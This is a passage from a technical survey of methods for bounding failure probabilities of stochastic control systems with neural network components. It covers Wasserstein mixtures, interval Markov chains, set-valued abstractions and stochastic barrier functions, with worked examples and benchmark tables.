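Suppose that the true state x and a state x̂ drawn from the mixture are paired so that the average of |x − x̂|² is at most θ². If x is unsafe, then either x̂ is within a distance r of the unsafe set, or the two states are more than r apart. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of the second case, so for every r above zero

P(x unsafe) ≤ P̂(x̂ within r of the unsafe set) + θ²/r².

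The last term is below 1 only if r is greater than θ. In the running example with cells of width 0.01, θ is 0.0029 and the best choice of r is about 0.1. The bound is then about 0.0014 at every step, which adds up to 0.014 over ten steps, compared with 0.09 from total variation with an absorbing state. Allowing for a noise standard deviation anywhere between 0.10 and 0.11 raises the per-step bound to about 0.022.

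The pendulum's radius is 0.355. If an unsafe set lies within 0.355 of practically all the mixture's probability, moving that probability into the unsafe set produces another distribution in the same ball, under which failure is almost certain. The ball therefore puts no useful limit on the failure probability. Even reducing the second term of the bound to 1 per cent requires r to be ten times the radius, or 3.55, which is larger than the distance from the pendulum's mean starting state, (−2, 0.8), to the origin.

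The absorbing state doesn't help here either, because it makes the closed-loop map discontinuous. States of 0.499 and 0.501 have completely different futures, but the recursion needs a map that sends nearby states to nearby states. Wasserstein bounds on a path therefore rely on summing over the steps.

The noise offers one more piece of information, since it keeps the mixture's density from being too high anywhere. Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, use this to bound the probability of crossing a flat boundary. The argument is short in one dimension, where the plain Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Suppose that these functions differ by D at the boundary. The mixture's function has slope at most 1/(σ√(2π)), and the true function can never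 decrease, so the gap between them can close only gradually on one side of the boundary. It encloses at least a triangle of height D, whose area is D²σ√(2π)/2. This area is at most θ, so

D² ≤ √(2/π) · θ/σ.

The bound on D is below 1 only when θ is less than 1.25σ. The noise has standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.022 in the pendulum's two coordinates, so the pendulum's radius is at least twelve times too large. The square root also makes the bound loose. With θ = 0.0029 and σ = 0.1, D can be as large as 0.15, about a hundred times the bound obtained by widening the unsafe set.

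### Planning with mixtures and learned distributions

Prattis and colleagues use the mixtures in predictive control and require each planned state to satisfy its constraint with 99 per cent probability. Their theorem guarantees this for linear constraints if the mixture has enough components, but only for a plan carried out without replanning.

Their experiments use three quantisation points per step, far too few for the theorem to apply. In the planar robot test, each noise component has a standard deviation of 0.032, so keeping D below 0.01 requires a radius of about 0.000004. With two-peaked noise, the robot's largest boundary violation in each run averaged 0.07 under the mixture controller. A simpler controller that approximates the state by a single Gaussian had no violations in the same test, at a slightly higher cost. On a second system, the mixture controller had no violations with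 either kind of noise, while the single-Gaussian controller violated the constraints with two-peaked noise.

*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, November 2026) dropped the assumption that the noise distribution is known. Its planner receives samples of the initial state and the noise. It uses one batch of samples to choose a bounded region and divide it into cells, and a second batch to count how many samples fall in each cell. Confidence intervals for the cell probabilities then limit how far the true distribution can be from a discrete one. The planner tracks the probability outside the region separately, so the noise can be unbounded.

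The planner propagates the resulting Wasserstein ball with the Lipschitz constant, so the radius grows quickly if the system does not contract. To limit this growth, the planner searches in stages. At selected points, it simulates the system from the start with fresh combinations of the samples and learns a new, smaller ball. The benchmarks include a neural model of a tractor with a trailer, though again the network represents the vehicle and the planner returns a fixed sequence of inputs. The guarantee bounds the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step separately. It holds with a chosen confidence, because an unrepresentative set of samples could produce a ball that does not contain the true distribution.

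## Interval Markov chains built from bounds on the network

An interval Markov chain is a finite Markov chain in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. Each transition has its own bounds, so a rare transition gets a small upper limit. The total variation bounds for Gaussian mixtures, by contrast, add the same error to every failure probability, however small. If there is also a choice of actions, the model is an interval Markov decision process.

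### From cells to probability intervals

The construction begins by dividing the safe set into cells. The running example, whose figures are again original calculations, has ten cells of width 0.1. Bound propagation then encloses the image of each cell, which is the set of values g(x) for x in the cell. The cell from 0 to 0.1 has the image 0 to 0.05.

From any state in that cell, the next state is Gaussian with a mean somewhere in the image. The probability of landing in a given target cell is highest when the mean is at the target's centre and falls as the mean moves away in either direction. Over the image, the probability is therefore greatest at the point nearest to the target's centre and least at the point farthest from it. For the target from 0.1 to 0.2, the nearest point is 0.05 and the farthest is 0, so the probability lies between 0.136 and 0.242.

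A single absorbing state, the sink, represents everything outside the safe set. The probability of moving there is the Gaussian mass outside the safe set, which is greatest when the mean is farthest from the set's centre. This probability is at most 3.4 in a million from the cell between 0 and 0.1, and at most 0.62 per cent from the cell between 0.4 and 0.5.

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) extends the rule to several dimensions. It lays the grid in whitened coordinates, so that the box formula gives each transition probability. If a box encloses the image, each factor in the formula can take its nearest or farthest point independently of the others. Linear bounds on the network give a tighter enclosure, a convex polytope. Over the polytope, the least probability is always at a corner, but finding the greatest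 requires a convex optimisation for every pair of cells. The paper therefore uses the box for nearly all pairs and the polytope only for the lower limits of targets that overlap the image.

Loose bounds on the network widen the probability intervals. The looser image found earlier for the cell from 0 to 0.1 runs from −0.07 to 0.12. With that image, the probability of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 could be anything from 0.041 to 0.367, and the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set rises about twentyfold, to 72 in a million.

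### Robust value iteration

Let Vₖ(q) be an upper bound on the probability of reaching the sink within k steps from cell q. It starts at V₀ = 0 for every cell and is always 1 for the sink. Each further step applies

Vₖ₊₁(q) = max Σ γ(q′) Vₖ(q′),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions γ that respect the intervals for leaving q. This backward recursion is called robust value iteration.

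Finding the maximum requires only sorting the targets from the highest Vₖ to the lowest and assigning probability in that order. Each target first gets its lower limit. The remaining probability then goes to the targets in order, raising each to its upper limit until the total reaches 1. The table shows the second update for the cell from 0 to 0.1.

| Target | V₁, in a million | Least probability | Greatest probability | Worst distribution |
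|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1,000,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000034 | 0.0000034 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 6,210 | 0.00003 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1,350 | 0.0013 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 233 | 0.0214 | 0.0606 | 0.0606 |
| −0.5 to −0.4 | 233 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| −0.4 to −0.3 | 72 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 32 | 0.1359 | 0.2417 | 0.2417 |
| −0.3 to −0.2 | 21 | 0.0060 | 0.0214 | 0.0214 |
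| −0.2 to −0.1 | 5.4 | 0.0606 | 0.1359 | 0.0856 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.3413 | 0.3829 | 0.3413 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 1.4 | 0.2417 | 0.3413 | 0.2417 |

The lower limits add up to 0.809, which leaves a probability of 0.191 to assign. The last of it goes to the cell from −0.2 to −0.1. Multiplying the last column by V₁ and summing gives V₂ = 37 in a million. The true two-step failure probability is 5.3 in a million from 0 and about 14 in a million from 0.1, the worst state in the cell.

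By the soundness theorem, the path failure probability over T steps from any state x in a cell q is at most V_T(q). The proof is by induction. The true distribution over the targets from x respects every interval, so it is one of the distributions over which the maximum is taken. If Vₖ is a valid bound at every target, then Vₖ₊₁(q) is a valid bound at x. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound by the same argument. Adams and colleagues state the theorem for a wider class of requirements, written in a temporal logic over finite runs. They also allow a choice of actions, and the recursion then uses the action with the best guaranteed result.

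In the running example, the bound for the cell from 0 to 0.1 is 0.00049 for 10 steps, 0.0057 for 100 and 0.056 for 1,000. It soon grows at a steady rate of 0.000058 per step. These values are about a third of the set erosion bounds and use only ten cells. The total variation bound for ten steps was 0.09, even with cells a tenth as wide.

In the interval chain, the discretisation error multiplies the failure probability instead of adding a fixed amount to it. After a few steps, the worst distribution is nearly a Gaussian centred at the upper end of the image. The chain then behaves as if the state were always at the upper edge of its cell. This shifts the long-run mean up by about 0.05 and raises the small probability of leaving the safe set by a factor of about seven. By a rough estimate, cells of width 0.01 would reduce the growth of the interval bound to about 10 in a million per step,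 below the 14.9 in a million from the comparison with a linear loop.

### Refinement and the cost of more dimensions

Splitting a cell gives each part a smaller image and so narrower probability intervals. If we halve the cell from 0 to 0.1, the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set in one step falls from 3.4 to 1.1 in a million for the left half and stays the same for the right half.

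Splitting every cell would be wasteful, so most methods use a score to choose which cells to split. Adams and colleagues score a cell by multiplying the gap between its upper and lower bounds by the total width of the intervals leading into it. A cell scores highly if its own result is uncertain and the chain may often pass through it. They then split each chosen cell along the dimension that the network's linear bounds stretch most.

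Refinement helps less as the number of dimensions grows. Ten cells per axis give 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 100,000 in five. Gaussian noise can move the state from any cell to any other, so no transition probability interval is exactly zero, and the five-dimensional chain has ten billion intervals. At 16 bytes each, they take up 160 gigabytes.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) reduces this storage by keeping separate intervals for each coordinate, so the set of possible next distributions is a product of one-dimensional sets. In the paper's small example, a state needs 9 stored transitions instead of 20. With ten cells per axis in five dimensions, each cell needs about 50 intervals instead of 100,000. The paper also proves that the product form can be tighter than ordinary intervals, because multiplying the coordinate bounds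 to get ordinary intervals loses the product structure.

IntervalMDP.jl, a software package for solving these models, works with the product form. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes tests of the package on a shared set of stochastic benchmarks, using a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. It measures accuracy by the average gap between the upper and lower bounds over all cells. This is sensible for comparing tools, but a small average gap can still be far larger than the probability of a rare failure. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) also divides the model into factors, and builds it from data.

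### Collision-avoidance networks

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies a related method to controllers that choose from a short list of actions. The networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or take no action when another aircraft approaches. Their logic is loosely modelled on ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

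Each aircraft follows one of three accelerations with fixed probabilities, so the noise here is discrete rather than Gaussian. After an advisory to climb or descend, the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. For each outcome, Katz and colleagues compute the set of states the cell can reach and assign the outcome's whole probability to the worst cell in that set. This gives a sound upper bound without probability intervals.

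The verification tool ReluVal determines which advisories a network could give somewhere in each cell. If there is more than one, the calculation uses the worst case and the algorithm splits the cell. To save time, the algorithm first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, it splits the cell without running ReluVal. The full problem took 11 minutes with this shortcut, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

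Knowing the advisories precisely was not enough. The table shows results for a reduced problem in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second and the encounter begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Cells that the algorithm splits | Final number of cells | Solving time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with several possible advisories | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
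| Also cells whose successors differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also cells whose successors differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also cells whose successors differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also cells where the advisories' risks differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The large improvements come from splitting cells whose successors (the cells that a single outcome can reach) have very different collision probabilities. When cells are coarse, the calculation assumes the worst successor at each of the 40 steps, and the resulting errors compound even if every advisory is known exactly. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

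For the full problem, Katz and colleagues prove that the collision probability is below 0.0605 from every starting state. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. When both begin in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations give lower values with a similar pattern. The 6 per cent bound is less worrying than it may sound, because it covers encounters that start on a collision course and involve a pilot who often responds wrongly. Early in the project, the analysis also exposed a bounds error in the way the networks' policy was generated.

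### Controllers that choose at random

A network trained by reinforcement learning often outputs a probability for each action, and the system samples its action from these probabilities, so the controller itself is random. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify such controllers for plants without noise. The intervals in their model bound the network's action probabilities over a region of states.

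The network's last step is a softmax, which turns one score per action into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Bacci and Parker bound each score over the region using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but computationally intensive optimisation method. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The formula in the paper uses one minus the lower limits, which would not always give a valid bound and may be a misprint. If the probability of any action varies by more than a threshold, they split the region and repeat.

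The method starts from the initial states and follows them forward, instead of laying down a grid in advance. Each region is a polyhedron whose faces point in fixed directions, and the choice of directions can decide whether the result is useful. In one test, a controller must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps from a large set of initial states. With octagons, which add diagonal faces, the method proves in 33 minutes that failure is impossible. With rectangles and the same settings, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.63.

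In another test, a car must avoid hitting the car in front for seven steps. With octagons, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 reduces the bound from 0.12 to 0.031 but raises the running time from 52 to 152 minutes. For an inverted pendulum, the bound over six steps is 0.057 and takes over an hour to compute. The controllers have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and most of these horizons are the longest that the method could handle in three hours. The number of regions grows as the method follows each action forward. Merging a region into an earlier one that contains it limits this growth but usually loosens the bound.

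### Gaussian noise with neural plants and controllers

Adams and colleagues use Gaussian noise and larger networks in their experiments, but the networks model the plant, as in Mazouz and colleagues' work. The actions switch between feedback controllers, and the method computes the switching rule.

| System | Hidden layers | Actions | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear system, two dimensions | 3 of 20 neurons | 4 | 1,500 | 65 s |
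| Car overtaking an obstacle, three dimensions | 4 of 50 neurons | 7 | 10,000 | 36 min |
| Nonlinear system, five dimensions | 5 of 100 neurons | 3 | 15,000 | 2 h |

The paper's table of settings appears to swap the first two systems, so the rows above match the settings to the descriptions in its text. For the car, the final grid has about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at its finest resolution. The five-dimensional result is the most impressive, since a uniform grid of 15,000 cells would have only about seven per axis. But these tests check whether the system has a high probability of reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, with a threshold of 0.95 for the car. None of them checks for a failure probability as low as a few in a million.

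The 2021 method of Sun and colleagues covers a ReLU controller with a linear plant and Gaussian noise, a setting closer to the running example. They encode every neuron exactly instead of relaxing the network, and give the problem to a satisfiability solver. The solver checks whether any state in one cell can reach another cell with probability at least q, and a binary search lowers q as far as possible.

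To keep the problem convex, the solver separately tests each inequality that defines the target. The probability of satisfying all of them is at most the smallest of the separate probabilities. In the running example, this gives an upper bound of 0.309 on the probability of moving from the cell [0, 0.1] to the cell [0.1, 0.2], compared with 0.242 from the box formula.

Sun and colleagues compute only upper limits, which usually add up to more than 1 (1.19 for this cell), so summing over all of them would exaggerate the risk. They avoid this with the same sorting rule, filling the worst targets first until the total reaches 1. Leaving out the lower limits has little effect here, raising V₂ only from 37.2 to 37.5 in a million.

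They also merge target cells that lie far apart. No single state in the starting cell is likely to reach both, so the limit for the pair can be much smaller than the sum of the two separate limits. They test the method on a robot that navigates by laser distance measurements with a 32-neuron controller, over horizons of three, six and nine steps. The bounds are tighter than those of an earlier interval method on the same coarse grid, and they stay above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs. The gap widens as the horizon grows.

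### What intervals lose

Merging helps because separate intervals don't record which probabilities can occur together. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small example that divides the noise into five equally likely pieces and the state space into six cells in a row. From the starting cell, the first piece of noise leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. The upper limits on the transition probabilities are therefore 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others, and the lower limits are all zero.

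These intervals allow a distribution with 1/5 in cell 1 and 2/5 in each of cells 2 and 3. The real system can't produce this distribution because the fifth piece of noise always leads to cell 5 or 6. If the first three cells are dangerous, the interval model overstates the risk by allowing the system to enter them with probability 1.

Adding limits for groups of cells removes some of these false distributions, but each update then requires a linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian prefer a set-valued model, based on planning research from 2007. Each piece of noise keeps its exact probability, and only the cell that it leads to is uncertain. For a failure bound, the update becomes

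Vₖ₊₁(q) = Σ P(c) · max Vₖ(q′),

where the sum is over the pieces of noise c and the maximum is over the cells that c can reach from q. Katz and colleagues had used essentially this rule for their finite list of accelerations. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and pieces of noise, its bounds are never looser than those of the interval model, with or without limits for groups.

They compare the models on a robot in two and three dimensions and on the temperatures of four connected rooms. The gap in the table is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds.

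| Test | Cells | Pieces of noise | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued | Solving time, intervals | Solving time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 dimensions | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.6 min | 0.7 min |
| Robot, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
| Robot, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 | 4.7 min | 10.6 min |
| Robot, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
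| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

The set-valued model roughly halves the gap for the robot and cuts it by a factor of seven for the rooms. It is faster on fine two-dimensional grids but slower in three and four dimensions, and it needs nearly three times as much memory for the rooms. For the rooms, which have a fixed controller stored as a table and a requirement covering 15 steps, the average upper bound on the failure probability falls from 0.143 to 0.025, while the simulated failure rate rounds to zero. None of these tests uses a neural network, but the method needs only an enclosure of the states reachable from each cell under each piece of noise. Bound propagation can compute this enclosure.

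The theorem compares two models that are both built from pieces of noise. It doesn't show that set-valued models are better than the intervals described at the start of this section, because those come from the box formula, which integrates the Gaussian exactly. If we divide the noise in the running example into pieces of width 0.1, the probability of moving from the cell between 0 and 0.1 to the cell between 0.1 and 0.2 lies between 0 and 0.477, compared with 0.136 to 0.242 from the box formula. The upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set in one step is 32 in a million in the set-valued model and 3.4 in a million with the box formula.

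Dividing the noise into pieces also brings back a form of truncation. With Gaussian noise, one piece must contain everything outside a bounded region. That piece can lead anywhere, so its whole probability counts as failure at every step in the worst case. In the two-dimensional robot test, the region extends seven standard deviations in each direction, so the loss is negligible.

The false distributions have little effect on the bound in the running example. Restricting the second update to true Gaussians with means between 0 and 0.05 would lower the bound only from 37.2 to 36.8 in a million. Set-valued models are more useful when noise enters the plant nonlinearly, as friction does in the three-dimensional robot test, because the box formula no longer applies.

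If the noise distribution is unknown, the intervals can be estimated from sampled runs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this construction for unknown nonlinear plants with a known bound on their Lipschitz constant. The guarantee then holds only with a certain confidence. The enlarged reachable sets also include transitions that never occur in the data, which makes some of the intervals' lower bounds zero.

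## Stochastic barrier functions and supermartingales

A barrier function assigns a number to each state, low where the system is safe and high where it is unsafe. The safety proof requires only a bound on how much that number can grow on average in one step. It does not require computing the distribution of the state at any step or, as with an interval Markov chain, bounding the probability of moving between every pair of cells.

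### The supermartingale inequality

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. If it also never goes negative, it rarely becomes large. For a non-negative supermartingale X₀, X₁, X₂, … and any λ > 0,

P(Xₖ ≥ λ at some step k) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

This is Ville's inequality. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding 100 coins.

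Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) give a short proof in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. If the process is stopped when it first reaches λ, it is still a supermartingale, so its mean at any step n is at most E[X₀]. The stopped value is at least λ if the process has reached λ by step n, and at least zero otherwise. Hence λ times the probability of reaching λ by step n is at most E[X₀]. Letting n grow gives the same bound for the probability of ever reaching λ.

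Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one fixed step. Ville's inequality covers all the steps together, so it needs no union bound.

### The additive barrier bound

In a closed loop with map g and disturbance w, a barrier function B satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- E[B(g(x) + w)] ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state.

Then, from the initial state x₀,

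path failure probability over T steps ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

To derive this bound, we freeze the state as soon as it becomes unsafe and let Xₖ = B(xₖ) + c(T − k). While the state is safe, B grows by at most c on average and the second term falls by c. Once the state is frozen, B stays constant and the second term keeps falling. X is therefore a non-negative supermartingale up to step T, and it is at least 1 if the system has failed. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the bound. For a set of initial states, the largest value of B over the set replaces B(x₀).

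Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, trace the result to Harold Kushner's 1960s work on stochastic stability. Their growth condition also lets B shrink by a constant factor at each step, which gives other finite-horizon formulas.

The proof fails if any of the conditions is missing. For example, in the random walk x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), with states above 0.5 unsafe, the function B = 2x does not change on average, starts at 0 and is at least 1 on the unsafe states. If B were allowed to be negative, this function would give a bound of zero for every horizon, yet the walk is certain to pass 0.5 eventually. If B did not have to be at least 1 on the unsafe states, B = 0 would "prove" that any system is safe.

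The growth condition has to hold at every safe state, including those that look harmless. In the running example (figures are again original calculations), the function 4x² grows on average only when the state is between about −0.105 and 0.115. A check that skipped this interval, where the state spends most of its time, would give c = 0 and imply that the loop never fails.

Gaussian noise with a bounded safe set also rules out a useful bound with c = 0. The closed loop eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, whereas c = 0 and B(x₀) < 1 would imply a positive probability of staying safe forever.

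### Two barriers for the running example

The simplest choice is B(x) = 4x², which equals 1 at both ends of the safe set. The mean of a squared Gaussian is its squared mean plus its variance, so for positive x

E[B] = 4(0.25x² + 0.01) = x² + 0.04.

The expected growth of B in one step is 0.04 − 3x² for x ≥ 0 and 0.04 − 3.64x² for x < 0. Both expressions are at most 0.04, so c = 0.04. Since B(0) = 0, the bound B(0) + cT is 0.04T. It is 0.4 for ten steps and reaches 1 at 25 steps, after which it gives no information about the probability.

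The second choice is B(x) = exp(30(x² − 0.25)), which also equals 1 at the ends. If y is Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², then

E[exp(λy²)] = exp(λm²/(1 − 2λσ²))/√(1 − 2λσ²), provided that 2λσ² < 1.

With λ = 30 and σ² = 0.01, the square root is √0.4, and for positive x

E[B] = e^(−7.5) · 1.581 · exp(18.75x²).

The growth is again largest at x = 0, where it is 0.581 · e^(−7.5). This gives c = 0.00032 and B(0) = 0.00055.

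| Barrier function | B(0) | c | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x² | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 | no bound | no bound |
| 16x⁴ | 0 | 0.0058 | 0.058 | 0.58 | no bound |
| (2x)¹⁰ | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | no bound |
| exp(30(x² − 0.25)) | 0.00055 | 0.00032 | 0.0038 | 0.033 | 0.32 |

Every row uses the same loop and theorem, yet c varies by a factor of 125. A good barrier is nearly flat where the state usually is and rises steeply near the edge. The quadratic equals 0.053 at a typical state of 0.115, which overstates the risk of failure from there.

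A barrier can be too steep, because large disturbances then contribute too much to the expectation. For the exponential, the best coefficient is about 33, with c = 0.00023, and at 50 the expectation becomes infinite. Santoyo and colleagues report that polynomials gave tighter bounds in practice than the exponential barriers of earlier work, but the powers of x in this table do not give tighter bounds than the exponential.

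The exponential barrier's bound is about twice the set-erosion bound, although neither calculation truncates the noise. For ten steps, the barrier's bound is nearly eight times the bound from the ten-cell interval chain.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić and colleagues extend the argument to an unlimited number of steps. Let p be the required probability of reaching the goal before an unsafe state, and x′ the next state. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V such that

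- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state,
- for some ε > 0, E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

We follow V along a run until the run reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p). If the run reaches the goal first, we set the value to 0 from then on. If V reaches 1/(1 − p) first, we freeze it there. The resulting process is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Because V loses ε per step on average and cannot fall below zero, one of the two events must eventually occur, and the expected number of steps before it does is at most V(x₀)/ε. Therefore, with probability at least p, the run reaches the goal without having entered an unsafe state.

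The infinite horizon is possible because the run stops at the goal, so the system only has to stay safe under Gaussian noise for the limited time it takes to get there. Without a goal, the steady decrease could end only at the threshold 1/(1 − p), which a run reaches with probability at most 1 − p, so no such V could exist for a positive p. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the system reaches the goal.

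In the running example, let the goal again be the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The exponential barrier alone does not work, because it still grows on average between 0.1 and 0.2, by up to 0.00031. Adding 0.001 to it everywhere outside the goal fixes this. From those states the loop lands in the goal with probability at least 0.47, so the added term falls by at least 0.00047 on average, and the total falls by at least 0.0003 at every safe state outside the goal. (This function jumps at the edge of the goal. The proof allows the jump, and a steep ramp would make the function continuous.)

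The sum is 0.0092 at x = 0.3 and at least 1.001 on unsafe states. Therefore, from 0.3, the loop reaches the goal before leaving the safe set with probability at least 0.991. The cruder argument in the first section gave a lower bound of 0.91 from any safe state. But the new certificate proves nothing from 0.5, where its value is already as high as on an unsafe state.

Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it together with the controller. They prove reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. They compared this with deriving a safety bound from a certificate that proves only that the system reaches the goal. This baseline gave 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third. Their theory assumes a compact state space, but Gaussian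 noise could push the state outside it.

### Sum-of-squares barriers for neural networks

Finding a good B by hand is impractical for most systems. If B is a polynomial, a computer can search for it with sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of polynomials cannot be negative, and semidefinite programming can search for such a decomposition efficiently. In the running example with B = 4x² and c = 0.04, the growth condition for positive x reduces to 3x² ≥ 0, which holds because 3x² is the square of √3·x.

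Most conditions need to hold only on part of the state space, say where h(x) ≥ 0. To prove that a polynomial γ is non-negative there, the program searches for sums of squares s₀ and s₁ such that γ = s₀ + s₁h.

A neural network spoils this scheme, because E[B(network(x) + w)] is not a polynomial in x. Mazouz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the network's output as a separate variable, y. On each region of the safe set, where two linear functions enclose the network, the program requires

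E[B(y + w)] ≤ B(x) + c

for every x in the region and every y between the two linear functions. The left side is a polynomial in y, since the expected powers of a Gaussian are known constants. The program minimises the largest initial value of B plus cT. B must have degree at least 2, because a linear function that isn't constant becomes negative somewhere.

Their 2022 experiments used polynomials of degree 4 and networks that imitate a whole closed loop. The table shows results with linear bounds on the network.

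| System | Hidden layers | Regions | c | Proved probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 1 of 64 neurons | 120 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 5 s |
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 5 of 64 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 6 min |
| Cart with pole, 4 dimensions | 1 of 128 | 3,840 | 0.385 | 0.599 | 3.7 h |
| Wheeled robot, 4 dimensions | 2 of 256 | 4,800 | 0.415 | 0.384 | 6.7 h |
| Wheeled robot, 5 dimensions | 1 of 512 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.9 h |
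| Double pendulum, 6 dimensions | 1 of 512 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 | 26 min |

The paper does not state the horizon for these results, but the values of c and the probabilities are consistent only with T = 1, so the guarantees appear to cover a single step. Over ten steps, even the best guarantee, with c = 0.005, would fall to about 0.95, and the others would become trivial lower bounds of zero.

The proved probability depends heavily on the quality of the bounds on the network. For the one-layer pendulum with 120 regions, replacing the linear bounds with constant ones lowers it from 0.995 to 0.468. Finer regions also help but take longer to compute. For the cart, going from 960 to 3,840 regions raises the probability from 0.375 to 0.599 and the time from 18 minutes to nearly four hours. Mazouz and colleagues identify this division into regions as the bottleneck in higher dimensions.

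A single c has to cover every region, so one badly bounded region weakens the result for all of them. Mazouz and colleagues address this with a design method that adds a corrective input only in regions where B grows too fast. For a pendulum with a two-layer network and 480 regions, the method adds corrections in 24 per cent of the regions. The corrections reduce c to 10⁻⁶ in all the tests with linear bounds and raise the proved safety probability to about 0.95 or more in nearly all of them. These guarantees apply to the corrected system and don't improve what is known about the original controller.

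### How the reach-avoid conditions compare

Several groups have proposed conditions for infinite-horizon reach-avoid proofs. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) shows how these conditions are related.

The most restrictive condition combines a barrier that has c = 0 on the whole safe set, including the goal, with a second function that decreases by at least ε per step outside the goal. The barrier has to prove that the system has a nonzero probability of staying safe forever, which is impossible with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set. The method then gives no guarantee, even if the system reaches its goal reliably.

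A weaker condition uses one function v, a lower bound on the probability of success. It requires v ≤ 1 on the goal, v ≤ 0 on unsafe states, and v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)] at safe states outside the goal. If the two-function condition holds, one minus its barrier is a valid v. The single-function condition is sound when the system cannot remain forever in safe states outside the goal. Under this assumption, a suitable v exists if and only if the success probability is at least p. A system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set always meets the assumption.

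Reach-avoid supermartingales have the additive form defined above and a multiplicative form, in which V shrinks by a constant factor instead of by ε. Any function that satisfies one form also satisfies the other with suitable constants. Both forms assume a robust invariant set that contains every trajectory. Under Gaussian noise, only the entire space meets this condition, but a smaller set can be used if V is also required to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside it. The search for V is also nonconvex, because the region where V must decrease depends on V itself.

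A discounted condition replaces v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)] with v(x) ≤ λE[v(x′)] for some λ below 1. It requires neither an invariant set nor the assumption that every run ends, and the search for v is convex once λ is fixed. Cao and colleagues prove that every reach-avoid supermartingale yields a solution to a variant of this condition that requires the inequality only where v is non-negative. Another convex condition keeps v undiscounted and adds a second, bounded function to rule out endless runs.

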